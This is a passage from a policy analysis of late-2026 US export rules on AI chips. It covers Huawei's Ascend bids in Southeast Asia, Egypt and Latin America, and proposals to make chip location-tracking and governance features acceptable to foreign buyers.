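While Malaysia was weighing its options, the United States changed the terms for everyone buying American chips in the region. BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that the rule has two main parts. The better-known one covers Chinese customers, and the other covers exports to particular countries.

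Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that serves companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, if the computing power involved exceeds a threshold. BIS set that threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", which adds up the total processing power of the chips. One B300 scores about 54,000, so:

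12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 chips

The threshold is equivalent to just over three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, about $9 million of B300s, or around 750 of the older H100s. A university group or small start-up from China could rent less computing power than that, but a company training a large model would quickly exceed it.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the start of the rule, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

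An operator therefore has to find out where each large customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A tenant with a Singapore address may have a Chinese parent several companies up the chain, so this can take much more work than looking at an invoice. The operator must also add up how much computing power its Chinese customers use, and it needs some idea of what they use it for to rely on the exemption.

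Governance features would help little with these checks, because neither a ping nor attestation identifies the company renting a chip. Usage metering might show that someone was training a large model, but the operator would still have to find out who. The rule may eventually make Washington more interested in monitoring what chips do, and buyers are more likely to resent that than a location check.

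The rule also requires a licence for chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, even when the buyer has no Chinese customers. American companies keep their exemption only if they file monthly reports. A local operator will have to wait for a licence and may then face reporting conditions.

### Why Southeast Asia is most exposed

The four Southeast Asian countries were more vulnerable to this change than the Gulf states, which had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. Before November 2026, an ordinary Malaysian or Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could generally buy these chips without a licence. Many of the region's data centres were built under those looser rules.

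The region also attracts both smuggling and remote use by Chinese developers, the two activities that the rule targets. The Singapore fraud cases and the gap in Malaysia's customs records raised suspicions of smuggling. According to the reports that Senator Tim Scott cited, Chinese developers had been using chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand remotely. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes this remote use as a loophole that Washington wanted to close. Closing it threatens the income of operators who built capacity for Chinese tenants, even if they have never let a chip leave their data centres.

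Malaysia has the most money at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. But two days after BIS issued the rule, Malaysia said its data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Defying the United States would have been expensive for Malaysia. BIS has threatened import restrictions and further chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia sends most of its electronics exports to the United States. Malaysia had also agreed in October 2025 to buy an estimated $150 billion of semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment, according to the White House's *JOINT STATEMENT ON UNITED STATES-MALAYSIA AGREEMENT ON RECIPROCAL TRADE* (2025).

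Singapore responded similarly, saying on 17 November that it was seeking "trusted access" to advanced AI chips (Digital Journal's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026)). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, assured legitimate businesses that they would keep their access to critical AI infrastructure (CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026)). Both governments were trying to stay inside the American system, and neither responded like a country about to replace Nvidia with Huawei.

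### Whether operators will turn to Huawei

The known Southeast Asian interest in Ascend predates the rule, which had been in force for barely two weeks by early December. Existing operators had until February to apply for licences. Any orders Huawei gains because of the rule would probably not appear until 2027.

A neocloud that lost its Chinese tenants could try to win them back by installing Ascend chips. But Chinese companies rented in Malaysia in large part to use Nvidia chips that US law kept out of China. They can already rent Ascend at home, where Huawei's engineers are close by. Some would still want computing power near their users in Southeast Asia, but Huawei would have to supply the chips from the same limited output that its customers in China are competing for.

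The neocloud would also risk losing its licences for Nvidia chips, and with them its tenants who have no ties to China. A company whose customers were nearly all Chinese would have less to lose and would be more likely to switch to Ascend. It would do so because of the ban on serving those customers, which is unrelated to governance features.

### Thailand and Indonesia

Huawei offered small numbers of Ascend 910Bs in Thailand and other countries in 2025, but no Thai buyer appears to have placed an order. Thailand's best-known sovereign AI company, SIAM.AI Cloud, is an Nvidia partner and rents out Nvidia chips. The Thai case is weak evidence about tracking because Huawei made its offer before Nvidia had announced any monitoring software, and the 910B was already an old chip.

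Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, a family of language models for local languages, was likewise developed partly by an Nvidia partner, the telecoms operator Indosat. In a commentary for the Asia Society, Ye and Daniels link the sovereign AI projects in Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia to fear that handing over too much critical technology creates security risks. They also warn that sovereign AI could become increasingly costly for Southeast Asia if the global market treats small countries only as buyers.

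The choices of SIAM.AI and Indosat suggest that wanting national control over AI is not enough to make a buyer choose Huawei. Both companies seek that control through local ownership and local models that run on American chips. But the licence requirement will slow this approach, and Huawei can now offer a better chip than it did in 2025. A Thai or Indonesian company that has waited six months for Nvidia's hardware may be more interested in Huawei's next offer.

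### Whether Malaysia is a pivotal buyer

Location reporting would almost certainly not push Malaysia's commercial industry as a whole to switch to Ascend. Oracle alone has planned a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia that includes a cluster with room for up to 131,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Domino Theory. The government's whole budget would buy only about a tenth as many of Huawei's 950DTs. American cloud companies have no reason to risk breaking their own country's law by using Ascend, and the new rule exempts them from the destination licence. Local neoclouds need Nvidia chips for most of their tenants, so they would switch only if location reporting were extremely burdensome.

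The choice between Huawei and Western chips is much closer for the government's project. Its budget equals about 0.5% of the investment that Malaysia's data centres have attracted since 2021. Huawei could supply it, Telekom Malaysia's staff already know Huawei's equipment, and a system for government use does not need to support hundreds of tenants whose code is written for CUDA.

But the Malaysian government was already leaning towards Huawei in September 2026, when Nvidia's software was still optional, so it was not pivotal. If it had signed then, data control, price and hedging would have explained the choice better than tracking.

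Malaysia's view of the two suppliers may have changed since. The American money makes Nvidia more attractive. If Malaysia could get the full $50 million only by choosing an American supplier, the offer would outweigh any burden from Nvidia's governance features smaller than that amount. The new licence requirement makes Nvidia less attractive, although Washington is unlikely to delay chips for a project it is helping to fund. If the two suppliers are now almost equally attractive, even a modest objection to Nvidia's tracking could decide which one gets the order.

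Telekom Malaysia might not have to accept the tracking, since it rents out Nvidia computing only as a sideline and may not count as a neocloud. If the government holds another tender, its security officials will have to decide whether Nvidia may receive readings from machines that hold intelligence data. They could ask for an offline system with inspections instead. If Nvidia or BIS refused and Malaysia then chose Huawei, that would be the first Huawei sale that could fairly be blamed on a governance feature.

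## Egypt and Latin America: Huawei's bids and the American reply

Egypt's case is better documented than Malaysia's, where the government considered Huawei's chips in private and outsiders still don't know how many it wanted. The Egyptian government invited bids for a group of AI data centres, and in August 2026 Bloomberg obtained documents showing what Huawei had offered and what the system was for. The US government then tried to organise an American counter-bid. This may be the first time the United States and China have competed for the same government tender for an AI data centre.

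### Huawei's offer to Cairo

Huawei offered Egypt 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud that would train AI models, and another 600 chips, which could be either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters. An Arabic version of Bloomberg's report, Al-Eqtisadiah's *هواوي تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026), adds that Huawei planned to finish the infrastructure in 12 months. On paper, the 2,008 chips have about as much computing power as 300 of Nvidia's B300s.

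The data centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of the public sector. Huawei is bidding with iFlytek, a Chinese surveillance-technology company. Both companies have been on the US Entity List since 2019. Their 102-page presentation describes software that identifies people and vehicles using a national population database and shows a whole city on one screen. One slide included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among its examples. A rival that offered only better chips would therefore match only part of the bid.

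Huawei had been building its presence in Egypt for years. Its Cairo cloud region opened in 2024, and the company planned to invest $300 million in Egypt within five years, according to Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. In September 2024, Egypt and China announced five technology agreements, including research in chip design and an Arabic language model. In April 2026, Huawei held a summit on AI data centres in Egypt and published a reference design for North African sites, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). Much of this work predates Nvidia's monitoring software.

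Egypt has not disclosed the value of the offer. Mohamed Azzam, a board member of an international association for technology management, told Alhurra that Huawei's processors were cheaper than Nvidia's and might be easier to obtain. He is probably right about availability, because AI chips bound for Egypt have needed US approval since 2023.

The claim about price is more doubtful. Buying 2,008 of Huawei's 950DT chips would cost about $75 million at the price the company was quoting Chinese customers in September 2026. Three hundred Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each would match their computing power for $12 million. Matching their memory speed, which often matters more for inference, would take about 1,000 B300s, or $40 million. Huawei would have to charge less than $20,000 a chip to beat Nvidia on memory speed per dollar, and less than about $6,000 to beat it on computing power per dollar. Nobody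 outside the tender can check whether it offered such a price.

### Washington's search for a counter-bid

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the other two did not reply. According to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer*, none of the three had confirmed it would take part. Some later accounts make the American response sound more advanced than it was. For example, the analyst firm theCUBE Research calls Egypt the first country to receive bids from both superpowers, but the American "counter-offer" it describes consists only of approaches to the three companies.

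American AI companies had not traditionally seen Egypt as a target market, and the small tender gave them little reason to reconsider. An order for 300 chips is about 0.005% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. Huawei has a much stronger motive to spend months on a small bid, because a sale would be the first known export of Ascend chips. The State Department could ask American companies to compete, but they would have to do a lot of work for very little revenue.

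A State Department spokesperson said Egypt was one of dozens of countries in talks about American AI, and that the United States was ready to work with them in ways that respected their sovereignty. It is unclear whether American officials also reminded Egypt of the BIS warning against using Ascend chips.

On the eve of Chinese President Xi Jinping's arrival in Cairo on 1 September, Alhurra reported that Egypt had not chosen a supplier and had not said when it would decide or whether it had received an American proposal. Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but no award or cancellation of the tender appears to have become public since, so it was apparently still open in early December 2026.

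### The Nvidia data centre is a separate project

A week after Xi's arrival, Egypt announced what news reports described as its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion project using Nvidia technology. Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), a Dutch version of a Bloomberg report, reported the announcement alongside Huawei's bid and Washington's attempt to counter it. Lee presented the project as a sign that China's technology ties in the region are broader than they are deep.

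Vodafone Business, Egypt's Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres across Africa, signed an agreement on 8 September to create a company called Africa Data Centers Egypt. Egypt's communications ministry witnessed the signing, but the project is not a response to the tender, and the partners will run the site as a business. Tanner reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* that Cassava is Nvidia's official cloud partner in Africa and that the site will rent out GPUs.

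The partners signed 13 days after Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid. They could hardly have planned and negotiated a project of this size in that time, so they almost certainly began before the American effort became public.

The headline figures of 200 megawatts and $1 billion are also the ministry's forecast for a distant final stage, if the partners complete the expansion. The site will start with 20 megawatts over three years and about $200 million of foreign investment. Even $1 billion would not fill a 200-megawatt site with Nvidia's best chips. At the Middle East Institute's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the site could support 100,000 chips, which would cost $4 billion at $40,000 each. Much of the space will probably hold ordinary servers or customers' own hardware. The Nvidia facility is one part of the project, under a separate agreement between Vodafone and Cassava.

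The new site could still reduce demand for Huawei's chips. By the same ratio, its first 20 megawatts could support about 10,000 chips, of which 300 B300s would be 3%. A civilian ministry could rent that many instead of buying its own. The armed forces are less likely to want their data in a commercial cloud run partly by foreign companies.

Lee mentions that Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium after Xi left. According to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*, Heka Data led that delegation, so it was apparently not the group the State Department had tried to assemble. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026) reports that in November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a separate $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's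 new capital.

| Egyptian project | Companies | Size | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tender | Huawei and iFlytek; no confirmed American bid | 2,008 Ascend chips offered | Apparently open |
| Africa Data Centers Egypt | Vodafone Business, Cassava, Elsewedy Electric | 20 MW at first, 200 MW planned | Agreement signed, September 2026 |
| Data centre and AI hub | Heka Data and an American consortium | Not known | Under discussion, September 2026 |
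| New capital data centre | Aedan Looking Glass, Magnom Properties | $750 million | Partnership announced, November 2026 |

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government already had a programme for this kind of competition, but it wasn't ready in August. President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages of hardware, data services, AI models, security and applications. US officials would then present the approved packages to foreign buyers as a standing "menu", the term used on the programme's website.

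Companies had submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports programme by the end of June. On 6 July, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) said the agency still had to review them. When Huawei's bid became public seven weeks later, the programme had produced no deals, and the State Department would not say whether federal money was available for Egypt, according to Stan.

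The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, having already renamed the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. The Next Web's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) lists the benefits for packages that foreign buyers choose: priority in talks between governments, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Faster reviews would address one of the main American weaknesses in Egypt, but referrals are less useful because a lender still has to approve the loan.

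Some of the packages would also suit Cairo better than others. The software company Salesforce, for example, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud platform. An Egyptian ministry might use them for office work, but they would not replace a training cluster for the armed forces.

A second phase fits the Egyptian tender better. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single deal and supply only the parts the customer needs. An American consortium could use this phase to bid in Cairo if the tender is still open.

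Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the scheme could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Egypt is a good test of this criticism. The government tender is a small contract that American companies had shown no sign of wanting, so public support might change the result. The Vodafone and Cassava project, however, went ahead without a designated package.

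### What probably matters to Cairo

There is no public evidence that location reporting or attestation influenced the Egyptian government. Nvidia's monitoring software was still optional when Huawei bid, and no American offer had set out terms that Egypt could reject. A location check would also reveal little that the licence application had not already disclosed.

American limits on how Egypt uses the chips could matter much more. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether Washington would restrict particular applications, but the licence requirement lets Washington do so. If BIS approved the chips on condition that Egypt didn't use them to identify people in the street, an Egyptian government that insisted on that use would have to buy from Huawei or break the condition. BIS might also want to monitor what the chips were doing, which would make the ban harder to evade, but the ban itself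 would still be the main reason to choose Huawei.

Mohamed Magdy, an Egyptian cybersecurity consultant, told Alhurra that keeping servers in Egypt does not guarantee control over software, encryption keys and system updates. That problem applies to Huawei's offer as much as to an American one. theCUBE Research compares the revocable US licence and the CLOUD Act with China's intelligence law and concludes that neither offer would give Egypt operational control.

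Speed is a more plausible attraction. Adeli argues that Egypt needs computing power quickly and that Huawei's main appeal is its promise to deliver it. Even G42 waited six months for its first authorisation under an agreement between governments. Egypt has no comparable agreement and cannot match the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge. If an American licence took six months and construction another 12, Huawei would finish first, provided it kept to its schedule.

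Diplomacy probably matters too. A person familiar with Huawei's approach told Bloomberg that its strategy in Africa largely follows China's relations with each country. Egypt has held joint military exercises with China, but it is also one of the United States' oldest Arab security partners, and its armed forces use American equipment that is subject to checks on its use. Egypt's government may be less troubled by American oversight than the trade groups expect. It also has a reason to leave the tender open, because each side may improve its offer to keep the other out.

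The Vodafone and Cassava site could well be the first in Egypt to face compulsory tracking. It will rent out GPUs, so it probably falls under the rule for foreign neoclouds that Nvidia announced on 30 November, almost three months after the partners signed. If they go ahead, that will be modest evidence that commercial operators outside the Gulf can accept the tracking software.

### Huawei's plans in Latin America

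Huawei has been more tentative in Latin America. In June 2026, Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, told Patrick that the company was studying whether to use the Ascend 950 in its cloud and AI services there. He gave no timeline and described the chips as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Under this arrangement, Latin American customers would rent computing time and Huawei would keep the hardware. Stan later misdescribed the study as being about whether to sell the chips in the region.

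Renting suits companies that cannot afford a cluster, and Huawei could start with a few racks and add more if demand grew. The overseas Ascend 950 service that Huawei opened in November may already be available to some of these companies.

That same month, Brazil came under the US licence requirement, which exempts American-owned companies. Brazilian firms that don't want to wait for a licence will probably rent from Amazon or Microsoft before they turn to Ascend. That would keep them on American chips but expose more of their data to the CLOUD Act. The BIS rule lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries, so the requirement could also reach others in the region.

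Brazil's government seems to want ties with both China and the United States. Stan reports that Brazil is building one Chinese and one American supercomputer. The Chinese machine may not be an Ascend system, so it is not a confirmed Ascend sale. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a completed Ascend export to Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

### What differs for poorer buyers

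Poorer governments usually want a few thousand chips at most, which Huawei can supply. For an American chipmaker, an order that small may hardly justify the cost of a bid. Egypt's small order did not deter Huawei, but because of its size the State Department had to look for American companies willing to compete.

These countries also have weaker access to American chips. Many lack the money and influence that helped the Gulf states win approvals, and American promises don't always produce a working data centre. An American project in Kenya, which the Biden administration had presented as a model for its AI diplomacy in Africa, has stalled. Alhurra quotes Azzam's argument that US restrictions could lead developing countries to buy whatever non-American systems are available, even slower ones. His argument is about access and would hold even if Nvidia's chips had no governance features.

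Credit also matters more, though its role in Egypt is unknown because neither side's financing terms are public. With the same loan terms as the earlier telecoms example, cheap Chinese credit would be worth roughly $11 million to the buyer of a $75 million system.

Foreign investors can reduce the need for a loan by bringing their own capital, as in the Vodafone and Cassava project. They will pay for a commercial cloud with customers in many industries, but are unlikely to pay for a military cluster that earns no income. Adeli cites reports that Egypt has discussed spending several hundred million dollars a year on data centres and cloud services until 2030, which would be enough to pay for the Huawei system without a loan. A poorer country would have more trouble finding the money, and might choose Huawei because of a Chinese loan before considering what Nvidia's chips report.

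## What changes if Huawei wins some of these contracts

The fifth premise is that Nvidia's lost sales would do the United States lasting harm. People who argue this point to three harms: American chipmakers lose revenue, Huawei's software gains users, and more of the world's computing power comes from chips that no American governance feature covers. Losing a contract the size of Egypt's would barely reduce Nvidia's revenue, so the case for lasting harm depends mainly on the other two harms.

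### Lost revenue

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $51.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or about $23 million an hour. Matching the computing power of Huawei's bid in Cairo would take 300 B300s, which would cost about $12 million, or half an hour's revenue. An order that matched the bid's memory speed instead would bring in less than two hours' revenue.

Nvidia might not lose even that, because while demand exceeds supply, it can sell the chips that one government turns down to another customer. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* quotes Huang as saying, when Nvidia published those results, that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Lost orders would hurt Nvidia more once supply caught up.

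Nvidia has already lost much of its share of the Chinese market. Huang put that share at about 95% before the export bans, in an interview quoted in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), and it had fallen to 34% by the first half of 2026. US controls started the decline, but by the time Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20, Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips. Transformer notes that American proposals to track exported chips seem to have added to Beijing's worries about the security of Nvidia's products, so governance features may have played some part. But China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers, and few third countries have chipmakers to promote.

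Huang also said in May 2026 that Huawei was "now exporting their technology out to the rest of the world", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If he meant Ascend chips, his claim was premature, since no completed export was public even seven months later.

### Huawei's software

The second harm should be taken seriously because of CUDA, which has tied developers to Nvidia's hardware for nearly two decades, as TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?* points out. Huawei would like CANN to do the same for Ascend. Adeli argues that the company that supplies a government's chips may later supply its cloud, security, maintenance and next generation of hardware. If that is right, whoever supplies the 2,008 chips in Cairo could also win much larger orders.

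Huawei has made its software easier to adopt. In September 2025 it set up a steering committee for CANN and promised to open the source code, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). By February 2026 it claimed to have 4 million Ascend developers, presumably most of them in China, and more than 3,000 software partners, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Wccftech describes a newer version, CANN Next, that organises work on the chip much as CUDA does, so that programmers can swap CUDA functions for close equivalents. Moving real code still takes effort, and CUDA has better documentation and more outside libraries, according to *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* by the research firm Forrester.

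Compatibility with CUDA also makes Ascend easier to leave. A ministry whose engineers work in PyTorch and have written few kernels of their own could move back to Nvidia without starting again.

Most of the Ascend ecosystem's growth would happen without these contracts. Chinese customers buy nearly all of Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek's engineers will keep improving the tools whether or not Egypt signs. Some dozens of engineers might learn to use Ascend by working with a few thousand chips abroad. A first foreign contract would probably help Huawei more by giving it a reference to show the next government, though that benefit is very hard to measure.

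### Computing power out of the features' reach

The third harm is easier to put into numbers. The share of a market's computing power that governance features cover is:

covered share = (1 − h) ÷ (1 − h + h × r)

Here h is Huawei's share of the chips, and r is an Ascend's performance as a fraction of a Western chip's. The example below rests on four assumptions:

- Third countries buy 1 million accelerators in a year (an invented figure that does not affect the percentages).
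- Every Western chip is a B300 with a working location check.
- Every Huawei chip is an Ascend 950DT, which no American feature covers.
- On paper, r is 0.148 for peak computing and 0.5 for memory speed. Performance on real work could differ.

| Huawei's share of chips | Uncovered computing, in B300s | Covered share of peak computing | Covered share of memory speed | Share of Huawei's estimated 950DT output in 2026 |
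|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (20,000) | 3,000 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 6% |
| 10% (100,000) | 14,800 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 31% |
| 30% (300,000) | 44,400 | 94.0% | 82.4% | 94% |

If Huawei sold 30% of the chips, the governance features could still cover 94% of the peak computing power. They could cover 82% of the memory speed, which is the better measure for buyers who only run existing models. But to reach a 30% share, Huawei would have to export almost every 950DT it is expected to make in 2026. If the best American chip has seventeen times the peak computing power of Huawei's best in 2027, as forecasters expect, the features could cover almost 98% of peak computing power at the same 30% share.

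Counting chips somewhat overstates coverage, because a buyer who needs a fixed amount of computing power will order more of the weaker chip. If Huawei supplied 30% of the computing power instead of 30% of the chips, coverage would fall to 70%. To do that, Huawei would need to export about 2 million Ascends, a third more than its estimated output for 2026.

Western chips that don't run the check could reduce coverage more than Huawei's sales do. Suppose a tenth of Western chips did not run it, because they were at isolated sites or for some other reason. At a 30% Huawei share, coverage of peak computing would fall from 94% to 85%, a bigger loss than Huawei's chips had caused. Dropping the features to avoid losing sales to Huawei would leave no chips covered.

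How much it matters that Ascends lack governance features depends on what the features are for. If the aim is to keep American chips out of China, it hardly matters, because China can already buy Huawei's chips at home. It matters more if the US government, or some future international body, wants to know who is training very large models. Ascends equivalent to 44,000 B300s might be enough to train one if a single owner had them all, but not if they were spread over a hundred ministries and telecoms operators.

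*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposes a version of the Chip Security Act for the defence bill, with a waiver that could apply if American chipmakers suffer serious losses to foreign rivals. The Commerce Department would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. It could waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if export controls had not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the Act. Commerce would first have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case, which would be hard to make while Huawei's known bids are for a few thousand chips.

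### What happened with Huawei's 5G networks

Washington has tried before to persuade other countries to avoid Huawei. During Trump's first term, American officials warned that China could use Huawei's 5G mobile networks to spy or cut off service. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) task force reviewed every country's official policy in about 2021, and CFR's *China’s Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race* counted eight countries besides the United States that had banned the company outright. Almost all were close US allies, such as Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom.

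Other governments kept Huawei out more quietly. France let operators' licences for Huawei equipment run out, and Canada delayed a decision for so long that its operators chose other suppliers. In eight more countries, including Singapore and Spain, the largest operators signed with Ericsson or Nokia without any public stand against Huawei. But four NATO members (Hungary, Iceland, the Netherlands and Turkey) still had Huawei in their 5G networks, as did Saudi Arabia and the UAE. CFR blamed the failures to exclude Huawei mainly on the lack of an American company that could supply a whole 5G network.

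Cost was another reason to keep Huawei. Poland's cybersecurity minister said cost made a ban unlikely, according to Fortune (2019). In the same report, AT&T's chief executive warned that Huawei's 4G equipment worked only with Huawei's 5G. An operator that wanted a different 5G supplier might have to replace its 4G network too.

Removing Chinese network equipment has cost more than early estimates suggested. Fortune (2019) reported that replacing it could cost rural American operators up to $1 billion. Congress later set aside about $1.9 billion. TechRadar's *The cost of replacing Huawei kit across the US* reported that this might fall well short, and in December 2024 Congress raised the total to nearly $5 billion. The British government expected its ban to cost up to £2 billion, whereas Capacity Media gives £18.2 billion by 2027. The higher figure probably includes the economic cost of delaying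 5G.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require mobile operators to remove components made by high-risk suppliers from their networks, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. Operators would have 36 months from the law's publication to phase them out, according to H/Advisors (2026). A KPMG study for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which has a clear interest in a high estimate, put the cost of replacing Chinese suppliers across 18 sectors at €367.8 billion by 2030. The proposal names no country, and Euronews (2026) notes that it could in theory be used against American suppliers too. It might one day give a European government that objects to American tracking a legal way to act against it.

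The comparison between 5G and AI chips is strongest on how buyers behave. Existing contracts, trained staff and Chinese credit helped Huawei keep its 5G customers, and they would help it sell Ascend to the same operators. American warnings about Huawei worked mainly on allies, which suggests that Egypt will be harder to persuade than Poland.

The comparison with 5G fails because the American product is better in AI chips and Huawei is short of supply. AI chips also lock buyers in less than network equipment does. Operators keep network equipment for a decade or more, and old and new parts must work together on every call. A data centre often replaces its accelerators after about five years, and an old Ascend cluster can run beside a new Nvidia one without exchanging data. Huawei's 5G also did not determine later choices in the Gulf, where G42 and Humain bought American chips even though their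 countries' phone networks used Huawei equipment.

Software could keep a customer dependent on Huawei long after the chips are gone. In Egypt, the surveillance system connected to the national population database might be the hardest part of Huawei's offer to replace, because police and officials would build their daily work around it and new Nvidia chips would not give them a substitute.

### Making the features easier to accept

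Several proposals would keep governance features while reducing the burden on buyers. These proposals became more urgent on 3 December 2026, when, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Senator Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the first time. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of those bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act appears to be one of the three. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have 270 days after enactment to propose detailed rules and would need to seek public comment, so foreign buyers could still influence the rules.

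The buyer's own government could run the checks, or at least witness them. Nobody seems to have published a full plan, but Senator Cotton suggested part of one in an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary. He proposed testing anti-diversion methods in Malaysia, with US and Malaysian officials working out customs procedures together (Office of Senator Cotton). The equipment would be cheap, at about $25,000 a year for each landmark server, according to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer. A Malaysian agency could run the server and send Washington only a pass or a fail.

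The chip's signature would stop that agency from inventing replies, but it could still misreport the timing or the server's position. Washington would probably want a second server or joint inspections. However, the Act requires only "periodic" inspections, and Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

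Some buyers seem to want a role in overseeing American AI chips. Malaysia already requires its own permits for their export and transit (AFP, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*, 2025), and G42 offered to build the system that would track its chips.

Independent code audits would address a different fear, that the software does more than its maker admits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an open-source design for a small processor that would enforce and report on agreed rules, and suggests encouraging Nvidia to publish the design of a similar module already in its GPUs. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a buyer who distrusts the designer must also check the hardware for backdoors and make sure the designer cannot misuse its power to sign firmware updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International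 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor would take one to three years for existing chips or servers, and two to five for new chips.

Britain is the clearest example of a buyer that wanted such audits, though its supplier was Huawei. From 2010, engineers at a dedicated centre examined Huawei's code for the British authorities. In 2020 the government still ordered Huawei out of the 5G network, after American sanctions made its chip supply uncertain. Nvidia could use audits to answer technical questions, but they could not protect it from a similar political decision.

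Collecting less data should be the easiest change. The CAIS Action Fund favours software that would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. Companies would keep the result and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is much less data than Fleet Intelligence collects, but it might not stay with companies, because Commerce could still keep its own record of where each chip is. Huizenga's text does direct Commerce to be flexible where countries have data-localisation or privacy laws. No buyer appears to have asked publicly for a location-only version, though it would suit governments that already worry about the CLOUD Act.

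Letting buyers choose the method would help isolated sites. CSET would allow this at first, then let BIS require the best methods after a trial period. Huizenga's text would also let Commerce set different requirements by region and company. That could spare low-risk buyers some requirements, but Malaysia might complain of second-tier status if it got stricter checks than Poland.

Buyers who fear remote disabling would need a firmer legal limit than the current text, which does not ban kill switches. Some supporters of location checks have wanted to go further. In 2024, IAPS foresaw that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places. A proposal on rebuilding.tech for conditional export controls includes licences stored on the chip that would restrict where it is used and by whom. Some security officials would oppose a ban because it would rule out such tools. A later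 Congress could also repeal it. Nvidia has argued publicly against kill switches, but the buyers in the Gulf, Malaysia and Egypt have not publicly demanded a ban.

Faster licences in exchange for verification is the proposal with the most visible demand. Six companies told Congress in June 2026 that the Act would bring "faster export approvals" and larger deals, according to an NBC News report quoted on Slashdot. One of them, GeoComply, said location checks would give honest buyers "a way to prove compliance" (NBC News). These companies would profit from the requirement, but Rudometkin, the Nvidia reseller with customers in Malaysia, was also willing to accept tracking in return for approvals. G42 got easier access to chips after offering to track them, though the offer was probably not the main reason.

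Malaysia fared worse. In August 2025, a former BIS official said the country's new permit rule might earn it an exemption from coming US restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). Fifteen months later, BIS instead put Malaysia under a licence requirement. Huizenga's text only calls for Commerce to report any recommendations for looser rules on chips with security mechanisms. If BIS had a fixed deadline to decide on applications from buyers who accept the checks, those buyers could plan around it.
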